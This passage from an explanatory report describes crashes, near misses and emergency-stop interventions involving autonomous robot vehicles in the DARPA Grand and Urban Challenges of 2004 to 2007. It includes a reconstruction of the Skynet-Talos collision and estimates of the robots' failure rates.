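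On the streets of Victorville, officials also used the pause to direct traffic. When Cornell's robot, Skynet, pulled out to pass a line of waiting cars, it ended up facing the truck from Ford and Delphi. Officials paused both, released the truck to drive past, and then released Skynet. They did the same minutes later when Ben came around the corner. Popular Mechanics' *DARPA Urban Challenge live blog* (2007) describes officials pausing Junior before it reached the place where two other robots had collided, which kept Junior away from the people trying to separate the two robots.

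### TerraMax's night in the desert

The longest pause came in 2005, when DARPA stopped TerraMax at sunset to protect the crew following it. According to DARPA, officials thought the truck could still finish within the ten-hour limit, so they let it continue the next day.

They therefore left the truck paused overnight, with its engine running to power the computers, and somebody added five gallons of diesel. DARPA ordered the truck to resume at sunrise, and it completed the course in nearly 13 hours of driving, at an average of 10.2 miles per hour. Disabling it would have been safer for anyone who had to go near it that night, but it could not then have restarted by itself in the morning.

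## Crashes and near misses, 2004 to 2007

Several robots crashed within seconds of starting the 2004 race, close to the crowd in the bleachers. An Acura entered by Palos Verdes High School drove straight from the start line into a retaining wall, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Contest Ends in Fall of the Machines*. *The Day Vehicles Started Driving Themselves* (2004), a reporter's eyewitness account, describes two more crashes. CajunBot, an all-terrain vehicle from Louisiana, went about 20 yards, sideswiped a concrete barrier and tried to climb over a bush. Team ENSCO's six-wheeled robot sped off into the roadside bushes and rolled over a few hundred yards out as it turned back toward the road. The robot leaked fuel and its team had to shut off the supply, according to Nagle's *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem* (2004).

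Nagle's table of results lists 13 robots as disabled, but the word often meant only that a vehicle had broken down. The DARPA notes quoted in the table use "command-disabled", which refers to the E-stop, for just four robots. Three of these were already stuck, so for those three the command ended a failed run and did not prevent a crash.

The fourth was TerraMax, a military truck, and accounts of its run differ. Engadget's *Grand Challenge Hijinks* (2004), which reprints parts of DARPA's first summary, reports that the truck backed up for half a mile before DARPA disabled it. In DARPA's later wording, it backed away from bushes several times and then could not go on. If the first version is right, the truck was reversing toward the crew assigned to follow it.

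### Fences, gates and a hairpin bend

Sandstorm, Carnegie Mellon's converted Humvee, went farther than any other robot in 2004 but hit several obstacles on the way. The Los Angeles Times reported that it crushed a corrugated metal gate at an observation point about two miles from the start. Its sensors detected the fence posts it hit, but its software did not steer around them. It later stopped for about five seconds, probably because interference had produced a false pause signal. It then pushed against a reinforced post for almost two minutes until the post fell. The chase crew let it continue, although the April 2003 rules had banned robots from pushing obstacles aside.

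At mile 7.4, Sandstorm cut the inside of a hairpin bend and its left wheels went over the bank at the edge. Scientific American describes it stranded on its belly with its wheels spinning. The rubber on the front wheels caught fire. After about 400 seconds the chase crew disabled the robot, and the brakes gripped so suddenly that they snapped both front half-shafts, which drive the wheels.

Caltech's truck, Bob, went through a fence after 1.3 miles, and the crew following it disabled it. According to DARPA's notes, Bob could not get back through the fence, but according to the eyewitness account, it returned to the road before it stopped. Caltech's *Autonomous Racing* says only that barbed wire ended the run.

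Other early reports are also unreliable on details. The Washington Times (2004) carried an Associated Press story in which a robot from Louisiana got caught in barbed wire. But according to DARPA's summary, the Louisiana robot brushed a wall, and the robot caught in wire was the University of Florida's.

### Close to the cameras in 2005

The Ford-Delphi truck left the 2005 course at a fork where it should have turned sharply left onto a narrow, half-hidden road. McBride and colleagues explain that its software combined conflicting steering preferences from several programs. The camera system's preference was for the wide road ahead, while the navigation system's was for the turn. The sensors also reported a pedestrian and a cloud of dust in the way. The software eventually settled on the turn, but because of the delay the truck went slightly off the course and was disqualified.

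A photograph in the paper shows a team member marking the correct road by standing where a DARPA photographer had been filming. The pedestrian was probably that photographer, and if so, the truck's hesitation was justified. McBride and colleagues do not say whether anyone used the E-stop.

Caltech's next robot, a van called Alice, crossed the concrete barrier and climbed the journalists' hill on the opening loop. According to the University of Florida's *UF robot car, though not a winner, turns in exciting performance* (2005), Alice turned right without warning and stopped a few feet short of the chain-link fence in front of the reporters and photographers. Officials paused the other robots until a crew had towed Alice away.

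In its account, the university does not say whether the E-stop, the slope or a fault stopped Alice. At 10 miles per hour, a vehicle covers a few feet in about a quarter of a second, less time than a person needs to react. The concrete may have slowed the van but did not keep it away from the press.

Carnegie Mellon's H1ghlander ran 20 feet past its stopping point at the finish line. Popular Science reported that the announcer pleaded "Please stop" over the loudspeakers.

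### A pause that failed

DARPA reported that robots struck only one traffic vehicle during the eight-day qualification event in 2007. It does not name the robot or describe the damage.

The Ford-Delphi team had two failures there that tested the E-stop. In the first, the truck jumped a curb and the jolt unseated a memory chip, which crashed the software for its main laser sensor. The truck kept rolling at idle speed, and officials paused it just before it hit a plastic banner.

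On its next attempt, after seven hours in the sun, the truck idled across a street and onto a lawn. Officials sent a pause command, which had no effect because the module that controlled the main brakes had registered too high a temperature and did not apply them. Officials then sent the disable command, which applied the parking brake through a separate circuit. The team had seen a similar fault during its site visit and had programmed the truck to shift into park during long stops, but this did not prevent the second failure.

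### Two buildings and a course-wide stop

During the 2007 race, TerraMax stood still for about twenty minutes while attempting a parking task. According to Oren, the 12-ton truck then suddenly accelerated, jumped a curb and headed for a building. DARPA says the truck was about to enter the old commissary when it was stopped; Oren identifies the building as the post exchange. The command center halted the whole course. Anyone who had walked up to the truck during those twenty minutes, thinking it had broken down, would have been in serious danger.

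Team UCF's Knight Rider also ended its race at a building, the carport where officials removed it.

### Seven encounters between robots

Fletcher and colleagues, from MIT and Cornell, used the race webcast and vehicle logs to list the collisions and near misses between robots. The list covers MIT's Talos, Cornell's Skynet, Pennsylvania's Ben, Virginia Tech's Odin, Team CarOLO's Caroline, Knight Rider and the Ford-Delphi truck. A planner stop is emergency braking triggered by a robot's own software.

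| Time into race | Robots | What happened | Who intervened, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1h 00m | Skynet, Ford-Delphi truck, Ben | Skynet pulled out to pass a queue and met the truck, then Ben | Officials paused Skynet and each oncoming robot before contact |
| 1h 30m | Ben, Knight Rider | Ben began to merge into Knight Rider, which officials had paused | Officials paused Ben before contact |
| 2h 00m | Caroline, Talos | Caroline turned left across Talos's path | Talos made a planner stop, then officials paused both |
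| 3h 00m | Caroline, Talos | Collision | Talos made a planner stop just before contact; officials paused both afterward |
| 4h 00m | Talos, Odin | Both entered a junction | No official; Talos braked and swerved left |
| 4h 30m | Skynet, Talos | Collision | Talos made a planner stop 0.55 seconds before contact; officials paused it 0.4 seconds before |
| 5h 20m | Talos, Ben | Talos turned left across Ben's path | No pause reported; Ben stopped |

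Talos appears in five of the seven encounters. It may have been unusually accident-prone, but the list probably also includes more of its incidents because the MIT team had Talos's logs. Officials prevented contact, or helped to prevent it, in the first three encounters, but their pauses came too late to prevent either collision.

DARPA calls the contact between Skynet and Talos the "first true accident" of the day and does not mention that Caroline and Talos had collided about 90 minutes earlier. The joint study is the better evidence because it uses Talos's logs and camera to describe the earlier collision. Caroline left the race shortly after that collision.

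The human drivers near the robots were cautious. When Ben passed Skynet in the first encounter, the driver of Ben's chase vehicle drove onto the curb to keep clear, although there was room on the road. DARPA later told teams that the traffic drivers were unnerved because they could not make eye contact with a robot, and had watched its front wheels to guess where it would go.

### How Skynet and Talos collided

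The collision happened where George Boulevard joined a one-way loop called the Main Circuit. Skynet, a Chevrolet Tahoe, arrived first and had to make a sharp turn. Fletcher and colleagues reconstruct what its software did next:

1. Skynet's software estimated the edges of the lane by drawing straight lines between the map points DARPA had supplied. On the sharp turn, this left out much of the real lane, and concrete barriers occupied a large part of what remained. Small changes in the sensor readings made the path appear blocked, so Skynet repeatedly tapped its brakes.
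2. The software then assigned some sensor readings to the wrong object, which created a phantom obstacle in the lane. Skynet braked hard. The phantom disappeared after about two seconds, but by then the software had classified the lane as blocked.
3. Skynet reversed to line up for the turn again. It then moved forward with its software set to ignore small obstacles.
4. The path again appeared blocked, so the software dropped the lane limits. It still found no way through. Its programmers had barred a second reversal to prevent an endless loop, so Skynet waited.

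Talos, a Land Rover, came up behind Skynet's chase vehicle. It should have waited there, but a mapping error had made the lane appear three meters too wide on the left. Talos's software normally smoothed out the gap between neighboring lanes, and it had kept doing so after two lanes merged into one. Talos drove past the chase vehicle, stopped at the line, found no traffic approaching from the left and pulled out around Skynet.

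Just then, Skynet's software found a clear path and the Tahoe began to move at about 1.5 meters per second (3.4 miles per hour). Talos treated anything slower than 3 meters per second as stationary, because walls and parked cars often appeared to move as its own viewpoint changed. It therefore did not predict that Skynet would advance. Talos would have passed Skynet without hitting it if Skynet had stayed still, and would have given way if Skynet had been moving faster than 3 meters per second.

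Skynet's software also failed to respond to Talos because the Land Rover was outside the estimated lane, and the lasers on Skynet's sides could not measure speed. Skynet began tracking Talos as a moving object only one second before contact and lost track of it about half a second later.

| Time from contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.55 s | Talos's software finds its path blocked and orders a planner stop; Talos is moving at about 2 m/s |
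| −0.40 s | DARPA pauses Talos, which is coasting |
| 0 | Contact, with Talos at 1.5 m/s |
| +0.75 s | Talos comes to rest |

The official who sent the pause must have recognized the danger before Talos's software did, because nobody could have seen the robot start to brake and responded within 0.15 seconds. Talos still slowed by only about 0.5 meters per second before contact. Firm braking at 6 meters per second squared could have stopped it from 2 meters per second in a third of a second, so the delay before the brakes took effect mattered a great deal. Skynet was moving forward, though, and might have hit Talos even if it had stopped.

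The vehicles had only minor scrapes and continued after officials separated them. Oren heard from a team member that a throttle bug had stalled Skynet, but the study's account is more reliable because it comes from the robot's logs. Fletcher and colleagues treat the lane-width error as a simple bug. They attribute most of the other causes to hard trade-offs. For example, a lower speed threshold would have made Talos react to more objects that were not really moving.

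### When safety measures contributed

The barriers that narrowed Skynet's turn stood beside a spectator area. They also made Skynet's sensors less reliable, because its lasers and radars tended to produce more false detections within 1.5 meters of an obstacle. Moving the barriers back would have given Skynet more room, but might have put the spectators closer to the road or left them less protected.

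A chase vehicle contributed to the collision between Caroline and Talos. Talos first planned a route around Caroline's chase vehicle to reach the exit of an open area. When the chase vehicle drove away, Talos switched to a more direct route that took it toward Caroline. Caroline then crept forward. Talos again classified a slow robot as stationary and tried to squeeze between Caroline and a fence. A chase driver could hardly have foreseen that moving out of the way would have this effect.

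The pause meant to let Ben pass Knight Rider led to their near miss. Ben's software could handle an ordinary pass, but not a lane change at the start of a two-lane road with a stopped vehicle in the target lane. Ben began to change lanes without accounting for Knight Rider.

A pause may also have ended a run in 2004. DARPA paused Team DAD's pickup at mile 6 to let a tow truck pass, and the pickup never got going again. According to DARPA's first summary, in Engadget, the pickup's sensors could not find the route for three hours. According to the later version, quoted by Nagle, the pickup was caught on a football-sized rock. Nagle suspected that it judged distance by comparing camera images as it moved, which would have left it without depth information while it stood still.

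McBride and colleagues report that the hand-held radios DARPA staff used in 2007 were powerful enough to make a widely used laser sensor on the robots lose data. Stanford's team noticed the problem first, and the manufacturer later confirmed it in the laboratory. McBride and colleagues do not link the interference to any particular crash.

### One failure in 100 miles

McBride and colleagues used the number of finishers to estimate how often the robots failed. If failures occur at random at a constant rate of α per mile, the chance of driving x miles without a failure is e^(−αx). Setting this equal to P, the share of starters that finished, gives α = −ln(P)/x.

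- In 2005, 5 of 23 robots finished 132 miles, so α = 1.526/132, or about 0.012 failures per mile.
- In 2007, 6 of 11 robots finished about 60 miles, so α = 0.606/60, or about 0.010 failures per mile.

Both figures are close to the team's guess for its own truck, but partly by luck. The 2007 rate would have been 0.0075 with one more finisher and 0.013 with one fewer.

The distances in DARPA's report to Congress also give reason to doubt that the failure rate was constant. The 23 robots of 2005 drove about 1,112 miles in total and 18 failed to finish, an average of one failure every 62 miles. Fourteen of those 18 stopped within the first 30 miles. The weaker robots dropped out early, and a single rate does not distinguish them from the finishers.

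The estimate measures unfinished runs, which are a poor guide to danger. The Ford-Delphi truck counts as a failure in 2007 because it waited too long at a stop sign, where its software mistook a road feature for a curb. Talos counts as a success despite two collisions and three near misses because it completed the race. Leonard, How and colleagues report in *A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle* that it finished fourth. Ben also counts as a success, although it might have crashed into Knight Rider if officials had not paused it.

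McBride and colleagues nevertheless compared the rate with US road statistics of one injury per 1.1 million miles and one death per 69 million. They concluded that human drivers were about 10,000 times better at preventing minor accidents and perhaps a million times better at avoiding fatal ones. They called the calculation "back-of-the-envelope" and made no scientific claim for its accuracy. The ratios compare robots that did not finish with people who were hurt or killed.

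### Injuries

Neither DARPA's account of the 2005 race in its report to Congress nor its page on the 2007 race states whether anyone was hurt. The press reports and team papers on these incidents do not settle the question either. A serious injury would very probably have made the news, since so many journalists were present, but a minor one, such as a bruise to the driver of the traffic vehicle struck in qualification, could easily have gone unreported.
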